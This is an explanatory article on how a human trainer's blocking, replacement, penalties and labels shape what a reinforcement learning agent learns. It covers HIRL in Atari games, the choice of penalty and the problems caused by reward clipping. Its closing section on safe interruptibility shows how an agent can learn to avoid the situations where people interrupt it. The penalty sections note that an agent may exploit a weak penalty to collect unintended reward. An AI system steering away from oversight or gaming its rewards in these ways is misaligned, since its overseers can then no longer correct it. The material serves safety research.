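# How a human trainer's blocking and labelling shape what a reinforcement learning agent learns

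## How a human trainer acts on a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It acts without being shown the correct answers, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that have scored well. In the simplest version, an engineer writes the scoring rule and no person takes part once learning has begun.

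Often a person, called the trainer, watches the agent and stops it before it does something dangerous, takes over the controls, or tells it afterwards that a move was good or bad. Trainers usually have a narrow purpose, such as keeping a robot from breaking itself, but the agent learns from everything that happens to it, including the interventions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) blocked an agent in the arcade game Space Invaders from shooting at one barrier, and it stayed away from the centre and right of the screen for many games, which nobody had meant to teach it. What the agent records and updates as it learns helps explain how a small intervention can have such an effect.

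### States, actions, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), includes a small game that illustrates all the basic terms. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. The squares between these corners are a cliff. The agent loses one point for every move, but stepping into the cliff loses it 100 points and sends it back to the start.

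The state is the situation the agent must act in, which here is just the square it stands on. An action is one of the four moves. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, which is −1 for an ordinary step and −100 for a fall. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may give either one fixed action or a probability for each action.

A Markov decision process is the formal description of such a game. It lists the states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor (explained below). "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state and reward. The cliff game meets this condition because how the agent reached a square doesn't affect what happens next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists an environment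 that changes over time as one way the condition can fail. A trainer can cause such a change, since the trainer is part of the environment from the agent's side. If the trainer gets tired or reconsiders what to block, the same move in the same square leads to different results at different times.

The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

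The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to finish sooner.

The action value, or Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. In the cliff game, the agent can keep a table of four Q-values for each square, one per move. Once these values are right, the agent can play well by taking the move with the highest value in its current square. Space Invaders has far too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead.

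The agent's value estimates are wrong at the start, and an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never correct them. It has to explore by trying actions and visiting states whose values it has not yet learned. A common method is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$.

### Two ways to update a value

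Each step of play yields one transition: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, use each transition to update the estimated value of the action just taken.

Q-learning adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, and moves the old value part of the way towards that sum. It does this whether or not the agent goes on to take that best action.

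$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Sarsa updates the value of an action by moving it part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the action the agent actually chooses next, even if that choice is random. The name stands for the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update.

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

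In both formulas $\alpha$ is the step size, which sets how far the value moves. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent is walking along the edge of the cliff. In the next square the best move is worth −6, but the agent randomly picks the move into the cliff, worth −110. Q-learning moves the old value towards −7, while Sarsa moves it towards −111.

Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it can estimate the value of the best policy from experience that another policy produced, such as old records or a different agent's play. Sarsa, an on-policy method, estimates the value of the policy the agent is currently following, including its exploration, so it needs fresh experience from that policy.

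Sutton and Barto ran both algorithms on the cliff game with one move in ten chosen at random. Q-learning learned the shortest path, right along the edge, and sometimes fell off because of the random moves. Sarsa learned a longer path further from the edge and collected more reward during training. The two agents learned different paths in the same game because they treat the next action differently. A trainer who changes the next action is therefore interfering at the point where the two algorithms differ.

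Many off-policy agents also store their transitions in a large memory and learn from random samples of it, so they can learn from the same transition many times. An intervention early in training can therefore keep affecting the agent for as long as its record stays in memory.

Both algorithms reach the correct values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and Barto point out that even in Q-learning, the agent's policy determines which states and actions get updated. If something keeps the agent out of half the board, its values for that half stay as they were, and more play elsewhere may never correct them.

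### What a trainer can change

The proposed action is the one the agent chooses, and the executed action is the one carried out after any intervention by the trainer. Without a trainer, the two are the same.

| Means | What the trainer does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops a proposed action before it takes effect | The transition, and so the states the agent visits |
| Replace | Sends a different action to the game, the replacement action | The transition, and so the states the agent visits |
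| Penalise | Gives a negative reward because the agent proposed a blocked action | The reward |
| Label | Marks an action in a state as acceptable or not | The training labels for a separate classifier |
| Take over | Steers for several steps | The states the agent visits, and the labels too if the agent learns to copy the trainer |
| Rate | Praises or criticises what the agent has just done | The reward, or the labels for a model that predicts the trainer's ratings |
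| Compare | Picks the better of two stretches of behaviour | The labels for a model that then supplies the reward |

Labelling on its own does nothing to the agent. It matters later, when a classifier trained on the labels starts to intervene.

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, divide a trainer's signals into guidance, which concerns future actions, and feedback, which concerns past ones. They also distinguish advice from demonstration, in which the trainer performs the task. By this definition, a takeover is a demonstration that begins partway through the agent's attempt. Feedback can be evaluative, which only judges the action, or corrective, which also tells the agent what it should have done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives an example of corrective feedback in which a person pushes a robot into the right position.

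A trainer can also compare attempts by picking the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is based on such comparisons, with people ranking a model's outputs, as *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) notes. A comparison can rank any two attempts, whereas a correction only sets an improved attempt against the agent's own attempt from the same starting point. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons therefore leave less doubt than corrections about what the trainer wants. But the proof concerns comparisons across the whole space of possible attempts, and a real person will make only a few.

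The table does not show where the trainer's signal enters the learning algorithm. This is a separate choice from what the trainer does, and the engineer usually makes it. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) distinguishes methods that turn advice into a numerical reward from methods that alter the agent's preferences among actions or bias its decision directly. A trainer who presses a "good" button may not know which method is in use.

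### A layer between agent and environment

Some of these interventions need no access to the learning algorithm. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, described them as a layer between the agent and its environment, which they called a protocol program. All actions, states and rewards pass through this layer, where the trainer can alter them. The agent remains a black box, so the same layer works with any learner.

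Their example is another grid, with lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the trainer sends no action to the game. The agent receives its current square as the "next" state, along with a reward of −200 or lower. It gets no signal that a person intervened, so in its data, staying in place and receiving the penalty are ordinary results of the move.

This generality has two drawbacks, which Abel and colleagues acknowledge. The agent cannot ask the trainer questions, and the trainer cannot tailor advice to the agent without knowing how it explores or what it has already learned. The second drawback matters more for unintended lessons, because a trainer who cannot see how the agent explores will have trouble predicting where it will go after a block.

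### Human intervention reinforcement learning

Two of the same researchers, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans, then worked with William Saunders and Girish Sastry on a version that used real people, called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). A model-free agent, which does not build a model to predict what its actions will do, has to cause an accident, or come close to causing one, before it can learn to avoid it. HIRL addresses this problem by having a person intervene. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that helped fund the work, compared that person to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who watches the road and takes the wheel if a crash looks imminent.

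HIRL is meant only to prevent catastrophes, which are outcomes the trainer will not accept even once. The agent may still perform badly in other ways. For example, a car that is still learning may drive too slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian.

At every time step, the trainer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action is acceptable, it goes through. If it would be catastrophic, the trainer blocks it, sends a safe action to the game instead, and replaces the game's reward with a penalty. The system saves the state and the proposed action, with a label for whether the trainer blocked it. Saunders and colleagues note that frequent blocking essentially changes the game's transition function. To the Space Invaders agent, the fire button appears to stop working under a barrier.

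Training runs in three phases. First, an untrained agent plays a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours while the trainer watches every frame. Saunders and Sastry were the trainers in these experiments, so they understood the scheme very well. Then the game pauses while the researchers train a Blocker, a neural network that learns to imitate the trainer's blocking decisions. They set it to err on the side of blocking too much. In the last phase, the Blocker replaces the trainer and oversees 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. It stays in place permanently, because an agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe can still forget what it learned or cause the catastrophe while exploring.

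The Blocker is meant to save human labour. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and they estimate that a person would have needed 125 hours to supervise all 5 million frames of training. That estimate looks low, unless the two counts treat skipped frames differently, because 5 million frames make 125 batches of 40,000, which would take 500 hours at four hours each.

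Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers declared one for each of three games:

- In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game.
- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on Level 1, which mostly means staying clear of the Coyote.

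The Space Invaders agent used Double DQN, an off-policy form of Q-learning, and stored up to a million transitions in memory. The Pong and Road Runner agents used A3C, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Under HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner became about fifty times rarer, though the Blocker still missed some catastrophic actions.

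All three catastrophes are what Saunders and colleagues call locally avoidable, meaning that a single well-timed action just beforehand prevents them. In Pong, the trainer has to notice that the paddle is about to enter the forbidden zone and move it up, which takes no skill at the game. Losing a point would have been much harder to prevent, because the mistake that causes it often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

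## Choosing what to block, what happens instead and what the agent is told

Anyone who sets up this kind of supervision has to decide which actions to block, what to send to the game instead, and what to record in the agent's stored transition. These decisions are separate. With the same block and the same replacement action, an agent may learn to avoid the blocked action, learn nothing about it, or learn to propose it more often, depending on what the transition records.

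### Which actions to block

In HIRL, the trainer's decisions define what counts as catastrophic. Nobody has to write a rule in advance to cover every dangerous action, and the trainer can wait to see which states the agent reaches. Abel and colleagues point out that this helps a trainer who only partly understands the environment.

Trainers have less reason to block poor play than to block catastrophes, where the first mistake already does the damage. An agent that drives a car too slowly earns less reward and can learn from that without help. A trainer who blocks slow driving removes the experience that would have taught the agent why it is bad, and may also be wrong about when it is bad.

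The trainer also has to decide how early to step in. The paddle in Pong can be turned back at the last moment, but a fast car has to be stopped sooner. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if nothing has gone wrong yet but every possible sequence of actions ends in an accident. Their example is a car so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that it will hit them even if it brakes immediately. Suppose braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car then needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and 40 metres to stop from 20. A trainer who waits until the pedestrian is 15 metres away can prevent the accident at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

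The action to block is therefore the one that would make the state irrecoverable, even though it may look harmless when the agent proposes it. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) formalise this by counting an action as safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and still offers at least one safe action. An agent that starts in such a state and takes only safe actions will never run out of them. But in their method a computer checks the actions, using a model of how the system moves. A person has to judge by eye how much room is left, which Abel and colleagues list among the limits of their own scheme. Saunders and colleagues expected HIRL to be less useful where acting at the last moment is not enough.

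### The cost of blocking too much

In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, but the rule against shooting barriers forbids this tactic. Saunders and colleagues report that their agent did not appear to use it, and that blocking it did not harm the agent's performance. A better agent might have scored higher by using the slit, and the block would have prevented this. The loss would be hard to notice, because an agent that can never hit a barrier produces no record of what it would have scored with the slit.

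The more cautious the trainer is, the more such losses occur. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative safety check leaves only trivial safe actions, such as a car standing at the side of the road forever. Their own check may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. Erring this way is right for preventing accidents, but each wrong rejection makes the task a little harder to learn or lowers the best score the agent can reach.

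Blocking poor actions can still help the agent when the trainer is certain that they are poor. Abel and colleagues tested this in Taxi, a grid game in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. Whenever the agent tried to drop the passenger anywhere else, a program blocked the action, left the taxi where it was and gave a reward of −0.01. Dropping a passenger in the wrong place is never useful in this game, and the block kept the agent out of the many states that follow from it. Two quite different learning algorithms earned more reward with the blocks than without them. One, R-MAX, builds a model of the game and plans with it, and it could solve the task after a small number of episodes.

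Trainers are rarely that certain. Abel and colleagues therefore asked what a trainer can safely block with only approximate knowledge. Suppose the trainer has an estimate $Q_H(s,a)$ of the value of every action in every state, and none of these estimates differs from the true optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$ by more than some number $\beta$. The trainer then keeps an action only if its estimate comes within $2\beta$ of the best estimate in that state, and blocks the rest:

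$$\text{keep } a \text{ if } \; Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta$$

This rule never blocks an optimal action. The estimate for the optimal action is at most $\beta$ too low, and the estimate for any other action is at most $\beta$ too high, so the optimal action's estimate is at most $2\beta$ below the highest estimate.

The rule also limits how bad the remaining actions can be. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and an optimal action is worth 10, but the trainer estimates it at 9. If 9 is the highest estimate in that state, the trainer keeps every action estimated at 7 or more. An action estimated at 7 may be worth only 6, which is 4 below the optimum. This is the worst case, so no remaining action is more than $4\beta$ below the best one.

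Abel and colleagues prove the result only for tabular problems, where the states and actions fit in a table. The trainer has to know $\beta$, and the estimates have to be that accurate everywhere, including in states nobody has visited. The stated result puts the value of the agent's whole policy within $4\beta$ of the optimum, but the proof bounds only the loss from a single action. Losing $4\beta$ at every step can add up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$, or $400\beta$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

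Even so, the result gives a sense of how much a trainer needs to know. In the lava grid, stepping into a pit is at least 200 points worse than the best move, so the rule is sure to block it as long as $\beta$ is below 50. Very rough estimates are enough to separate catastrophes from everything else, though separating good moves from slightly worse ones takes much better estimates. A trainer who has never thought of the slit tactic may also undervalue those shots by far more than they would admit to, and then the guarantee no longer covers the tactic.

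### What to send instead

When the trainer blocks an action, something else has to happen in the game instead. Saunders and colleagues handled this differently in each of their three games.

In Pong, the replacement action was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action with "fire" removed, so an attempt to shoot while moving left became a plain move left. In Road Runner, no single action is safe everywhere, so the agent received a penalty and had to choose again until it proposed an acceptable action. The Blocker never blocked the action it rated least likely to be catastrophic, so the agent always had at least one allowed action.

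Krasowski and colleagues describe three further methods. A program can pick a safe action at random, remove the unsafe actions before the agent chooses (masking), or execute the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed (projection).

A mask rescales the agent's probabilities so that those of the allowed actions add up to one:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{\text{allowed } b} \pi(b \mid s)}$$

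Masking requires someone to judge every action in a state before the agent picks one, whereas a HIRL trainer judges only the action the agent proposes. Masking is therefore better done by a program than by a person.

The method matters because it decides which actions the agent gets to experience. Suppose the ship in Space Invaders is under a barrier. The agent proposes to fire while moving left 40% of the time, to fire while standing still 20%, to move left 20%, to move right 10%, and to do nothing 10%. The trainer blocks both kinds of shot, so 60% of the proposals need a replacement. The game then receives these actions:

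| Replacement | Left | Right | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "do nothing" | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Same action without "fire" | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Random safe action | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Choose again, or mask | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If the same fixed action replaces every blocked one, the agent sees a great deal of that action and its consequences. Removing "fire" from a blocked action leaves the agent's movement unchanged. A random replacement is equally likely to be any of the safe actions, which gives the agent more varied experience but makes less use of what it has already learned. Letting the agent choose again keeps its preferences among the safe actions, at least until the penalties start to change them.

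Replacement also changes the game the agent is learning. If the replacement depends only on the state, every blocked action in that state has the same consequences. Krasowski and colleagues write the new transition function as

$$T_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed} \\ \sum_{b} \pi_r(b \mid s)\, T(s,b,s') & \text{if } a \text{ is blocked} \end{cases}$$

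where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and $\pi_r(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the replacement is $b$. The proposed action $a$ does not appear in the second line at all, so the agent can't learn from the outcome which of two blocked actions was worse.

Projection has a similar problem, although its replacement does depend on the proposal. It makes most sense when actions are quantities such as speed or force, because "closest" may have no useful meaning for the buttons of an arcade game. If the limit is 50 kilometres per hour, proposals of 55 and 90 both become 50 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates values, assigns 55 and 90 the same value, so it gives the agent no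 reason to move from 90 back towards the limit. The agent also spends too much time exactly at the limit and too little at the moderate speeds below it.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a quadrotor (a small drone with four rotors) hovering in place. A program did the blocking. They used five learning algorithms, counting the continuous and discrete versions of one separately, and trained each combination ten times. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it needed fewer interventions. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has the formulas for it. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the program unable to find any safe action, and an action right at the limit often left few safe choices for the next step. But both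 tasks are small stabilisation tasks, and the masking method for continuous actions was a simple one that they devised themselves. They say it remains unclear how much the choice of replacement matters in harder tasks.

### Results in Pong and Space Invaders

HIRL agents caused no catastrophes in these two games, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand. In Pong, the unsupervised agent had no reason to stay out of the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, the agents had a reason to spare the barriers but never became good enough to learn it. The high count shows that the agents would not have avoided these outcomes by chance, but it is little evidence of how HIRL compares with other safety methods.

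The agents also had to learn the game, since an agent could avoid catastrophes by never moving. Saunders and colleagues considered whether frequent blocking might make the games harder to learn, but found no sign that it did. The HIRL agents scored well, and they improved faster and earned more reward than agents that were penalized but not blocked.

Abel and colleagues had found much the same in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong in which they defined a catastrophe as the paddle exceeding a speed limit. A program blocked some agents from speeding, while others could speed but lost a lot of reward when they did. After 400,000 actions the unblocked agents played almost as well as the blocked ones, but their total reward over training was about five times worse. The blocked agents had experienced many odd transitions in which their action had no effect, but this did not seem to hinder their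 learning.

These results show that blocking can work without spoiling the agent's play, at least in games where the trainer's job is about as simple as possible.

### What goes into the agent's memory

After a block, the stored transition could contain the proposed action or the executed one, with or without a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four schemes. In all of them, the next state is the one that followed the executed action.

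- **Naive:** the proposed action, with the reward that the executed action earned.
- **Adaption penalty:** the proposed action, with that reward plus a penalty.
- **Safe action:** the executed action, with the reward it earned.
- **Both:** two transitions, one as in the adaption penalty scheme and one as in the safe action scheme.

HIRL comes closest to the adaption penalty scheme, except that its penalty replaces the reward instead of being added to it.

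A single Q-learning update shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the agent proposes action $a$, and the trainer blocks it and sends the safe action $b$ instead. Both actions currently have a value of 0. The game gives no reward for this step, and the best action in the next state is worth 4. The step size is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the penalty is −10.

Under the naive scheme, the agent updates the value of $a$. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which comes to $0 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. The old value moves halfway towards it:

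$$Q(s,a) = 0 + 0.5 \times (3.6 - 0) = 1.8$$

With the penalty, the target becomes $-10 + 3.6 = -6.4$:

$$Q(s,a) = 0 + 0.5 \times (-6.4 - 0) = -3.2$$

Under the safe action scheme, the first calculation applies to $b$ instead, and the value of $a$ does not change.

| Scheme | Value of the blocked action $a$ | Value of the safe action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 0 |
| Adaption penalty | −3.2 | 0 |
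| Safe action | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | −3.2 | 1.8 |

After the naive update, the agent prefers the action the trainer has just blocked. Proposing $a$ led to a good state because the trainer stepped in, so the value of 1.8 is correct only while the trainer keeps doing so.

The adaption penalty teaches the agent to avoid $a$ but nothing about $b$, even though $b$ is what happened. The agent must learn for itself that $b$ is a good choice.

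The safe action scheme has the opposite gap. The agent learns that $b$ is good, and $a$ keeps whatever value it started with. Here that does no harm, since 1.8 is more than 0. In the cliff game, however, every move costs a point, so the values of all the moves the agent really makes soon fall below zero. A blocked move that stayed at 0 would look like the best one on the board, and the agent would propose it again and again. (This applies to a table of values. In a neural network, an update to one action can also shift the values of others.)

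Storing both transitions was not the best scheme in the benchmark, even though it ranks the two actions correctly after a single update.

### What the benchmark found

On average across the five algorithms, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions on the quadrotor, with either random replacement or projection. The safe action and "both" schemes improved the results with projection but made them worse with random replacement.

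The differences are clearest for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an on-policy algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Krasowski and colleagues tested the trained agents over 30 episodes, with the safety check still in place. These are the average results with random replacement, where a reward closer to zero is better and the intervention rate is the share of steps at which the program changed the action:

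| Scheme | Reward, continuous actions | Intervention rate | Reward, discrete actions | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.39 | 23% | −0.13 | 2% |
| Adaption penalty | −0.28 | 10% | −0.11 | 0% |
| Safe action | −0.43 | 86% | −0.42 | 82% |
| Both | −0.36 | 41% | −0.38 | 32% |

With the safe action scheme, the program still overrode the agent on more than four in five steps after training. The agent had not been penalised for proposing unsafe actions, and PPO's updates assume that the current policy chose the stored actions, but it had not chosen the replacements. The "both" scheme also trained the agent on replacements, which probably explains why it did worse than the penalty alone.

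The penalty's advantage over the naive scheme is less certain. With discrete actions, the two rewards differ by 0.02, while each varied by 0.10 or more. With continuous actions, when the program used a fixed failsafe action instead of a random one, the naive scheme earned slightly more than the penalty (−0.27 against −0.31) but needed interventions at 27% of steps, compared with 8%. So the penalty reduced the agent's reliance on the safety check more dependably than it raised the reward.

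For the other algorithms, the choice hardly mattered. With random replacement, the four average rewards lay between −0.05 and −0.07 for DQN, the family of Q-learning methods to which the Space Invaders agent belonged. They were just as close together for the two other off-policy algorithms. On the pendulum, nearly every combination did equally well. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the adaption penalty wherever possible, and the safe action scheme only for off-policy algorithms. Their advice on the adaption penalty rests mostly on PPO and one task. They also warn that a penalty can fail in other environments, because an agent may find an unintended way to collect reward.

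### How large the penalty has to be

If the trainer blocks every attempt and adds the penalty to the replacement's reward, even a tiny penalty is enough in the long run to teach the agent not to propose the blocked action. Proposing it leads to the same next state as choosing the replacement directly, and to the same reward minus the penalty, so it can never be the better choice once the agent has learned both values. The −0.01 penalty in the Taxi experiment fits this, although there the taxi stayed where it was when an action was blocked.

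When the penalty replaces the reward, as in HIRL, it also has to be worse than any reward the replacement action could have earned. Suppose the replacement action would have lost the agent 20 points and the penalty is only 10. By proposing the blocked action, the agent gets the same result in the game as if it had chosen the replacement itself, but loses 10 points instead of 20, so it learns to seek out the block.

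When some attempts get through, the penalty must be much larger, because the agent then weighs it against everything it could gain from the catastrophe. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) states the general problem as finding the constant penalties for which the best policy is both safe and as good as any safe policy can be. In a small example from *ROSARL* (2023), a penalty of 1 point for entering the unsafe state is too small, and the best policy goes straight there to avoid lingering in another state. Once the penalty exceeds 2 points, the best policy avoids the unsafe state. The penalty needed also depends on the size of the problem.

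Thomas and colleagues work out a sufficient size for problems without randomness. Rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and after an accident the agent is stuck and receives $-C$ at every step from then on. They compare the worst safe future with the best unsafe one. An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ at every step, which adds up to $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that takes an unsafe action may still earn $r_{\max}$ for up to $H$ steps before the accident happens, and only then does it start to pay. Safe actions always come out ahead if

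$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

The delay $H$ matters most here, because discounting shrinks distant penalties. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, $C$ has to exceed 0.11 if the accident follows one step later, 1.87 after ten steps, and about 193 after fifty. This is another reason to act on the early mistake. If the trainer blocks the action that would make the state irrecoverable and penalises the agent right then, the penalty does not have to be larger to offset a delay.

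Saunders and colleagues applied the same idea to the agents that were penalised but not blocked. They made the penalty larger than the best total score an agent had achieved, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so that no later gain could make up for a catastrophe.

### Why reward clipping gets in the way

They couldn't do this in Space Invaders because their DQN agent used reward clipping. Clipping turns every positive reward into +1 and every negative one into −1, so a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 10,000 both reach the agent as −1. Atari games keep score on very different scales, and clipping lets the same settings work for all of them.

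A penalty of that size no longer exceeds what the agent can gain. For example, an unblocked agent might shoot a slit through its barrier and use it to hit two extra invaders, one after ten steps and one after twenty. With a discount factor of 0.99, these hits are worth $0.90 + 0.82 = 1.72$. The clipped penalty subtracts 1, so the agent still gains 0.72 by doing what the trainer wanted to forbid.

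Clipping weakens the penalty's effect even when the trainer blocks every attempt. In the worked example, a penalty of −10 becomes −1, and the target for the blocked action rises to $-1 + 3.6 = 2.6$. After one update, the action's value is 1.3 instead of −3.2. The safe action still has a value of 0, so the agent prefers the blocked one. If the value of the next state stays at 4 and the agent tries the safe action often enough, the blocked action's value eventually settles at 2.6 and the safe action's at 3.6. While the agent is learning this, the block prevents the catastrophe.

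Saunders and colleagues suggest changing DQN to handle rewards of very different sizes. They add that deep reinforcement learning algorithms will not always work well with extreme outlier rewards, so removing reward clipping and choosing an enormous penalty may cause other problems.

A penalty can also vary with the size of the agent's mistake. This is the usual remedy for action aliasing, where the agent can't tell a proposal of 55 from one of 90. Markgraf and colleagues subtract

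$$w \times (\text{proposed action} - \text{executed action})^2$$

from the reward, with a weight $w$ that the engineer chooses. With a limit of 50, the proposal of 55 now costs $25w$ and the proposal of 90 costs $1{,}600w$, so the agent has a reason to move back towards the limit. A constant penalty would make both equally bad. Markgraf and colleagues note that agents with proportional penalties often did better in earlier studies than agents with constant penalties or none, though in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues a constant one was already enough to improve results.

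Markgraf and colleagues tried four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2 on four simulated tasks. The penalty clearly helped one of their algorithms, A2C, to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, but too large a weight could considerably reduce performance on the pendulum. In a navigation task, where an agent had to find the shortest way to a goal past obstacles, A2C did slightly worse with the penalty. The best route runs close to the obstacles, where blocks are most likely, so the penalty probably discouraged the agent from taking it.

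## How different learning algorithms respond to being overridden

A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so a carried box earns a reward of 1 and sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and bring it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), use this example to show how sensible interventions can spoil a task. Ignoring the walk to the door, a trip outside now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot earns more by staying in and sorting.

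Although the reward function is correct here and the person intervenes only when necessary, the robot can still learn the wrong task. Whether it does depends on its learning algorithm and on which action the stored transition contains.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. A safely interruptible robot would keep going outside even if a person brought it back in whenever it rained. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) restate this in terms of value. After enough training, the learned policy should have the same expected value whether or not people could interrupt the agent during training.

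This is different from being able to stop the agent, which El Mhamdi and colleagues say is not a technical challenge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "interruptibility" in a broader sense. There, an agent is interruptible if the people in charge can halt it, change its course or undo what it has done whenever they need to, without causing harm, and if it has no way to interfere with the controls they use for this. The warehouse robot could meet that definition and still learn to stay indoors.

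In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, an interruption has three parts. A function $I(s)$ determines whether to interrupt the agent in state $s$, a probability $\theta$ determines whether the interruption takes effect, and an interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ chooses the actions while it lasts. If the agent's own policy is $\pi$, the probability that action $a$ is executed is

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

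The interruption therefore changes the agent's behaviour, not the environment. The stored data look as if the agent had decided to turn back. With Abel and colleagues' protocol program, by contrast, the data contain the move the agent proposed.

Deleting the interrupted steps from memory can distort what the agent learns. Suppose a door leads to an empty corridor half the time and a crowded one the other half, and the trainer stops the robot whenever it comes out in the crowded one. If the engineer deletes every transition that ended in a stop, the door always leads to the empty corridor in the remaining data. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that deletion is harmless if the decision to interrupt depends only on the situation before the action, not on where the action led.

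### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong prove that learning to earn the most reward under interruptions can conflict with safe interruptibility. Their proof uses a game with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ earns 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, $a$ also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which earns nothing.

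If nobody interrupts, the agent should always take $a$. It then earns 1 at every step, which is worth

$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$$

Now suppose that an interruption happens with probability $\theta$ whenever the agent is in the second state. The first step still earns 1. The second earns $1-\theta$ on average, which discounting halves. All later steps together are worth at most 0.5, so the value of always proposing $a$ is at most

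$$1 + 0.5(1-\theta) + 0.5 = 2 - 0.5\,\theta$$

That is 1.75 when interruptions happen half the time, and less when they happen more often. An agent that always takes $b$ never enters the second state, so nobody interrupts it. It earns 0.9 at every step, which is worth 1.8.

An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore learn to take $b$ and stay away from the second state. If the interruptions later stop for good, it will be following a policy worth 1.8 when one worth 2 is available. The trainer may not notice, because the agent no longer does anything that calls for an interruption.

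### Which next action goes into the update

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to other kinds of override and other algorithms. Its model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function to an ordinary Markov decision process. This function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. If nothing interferes, it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$.

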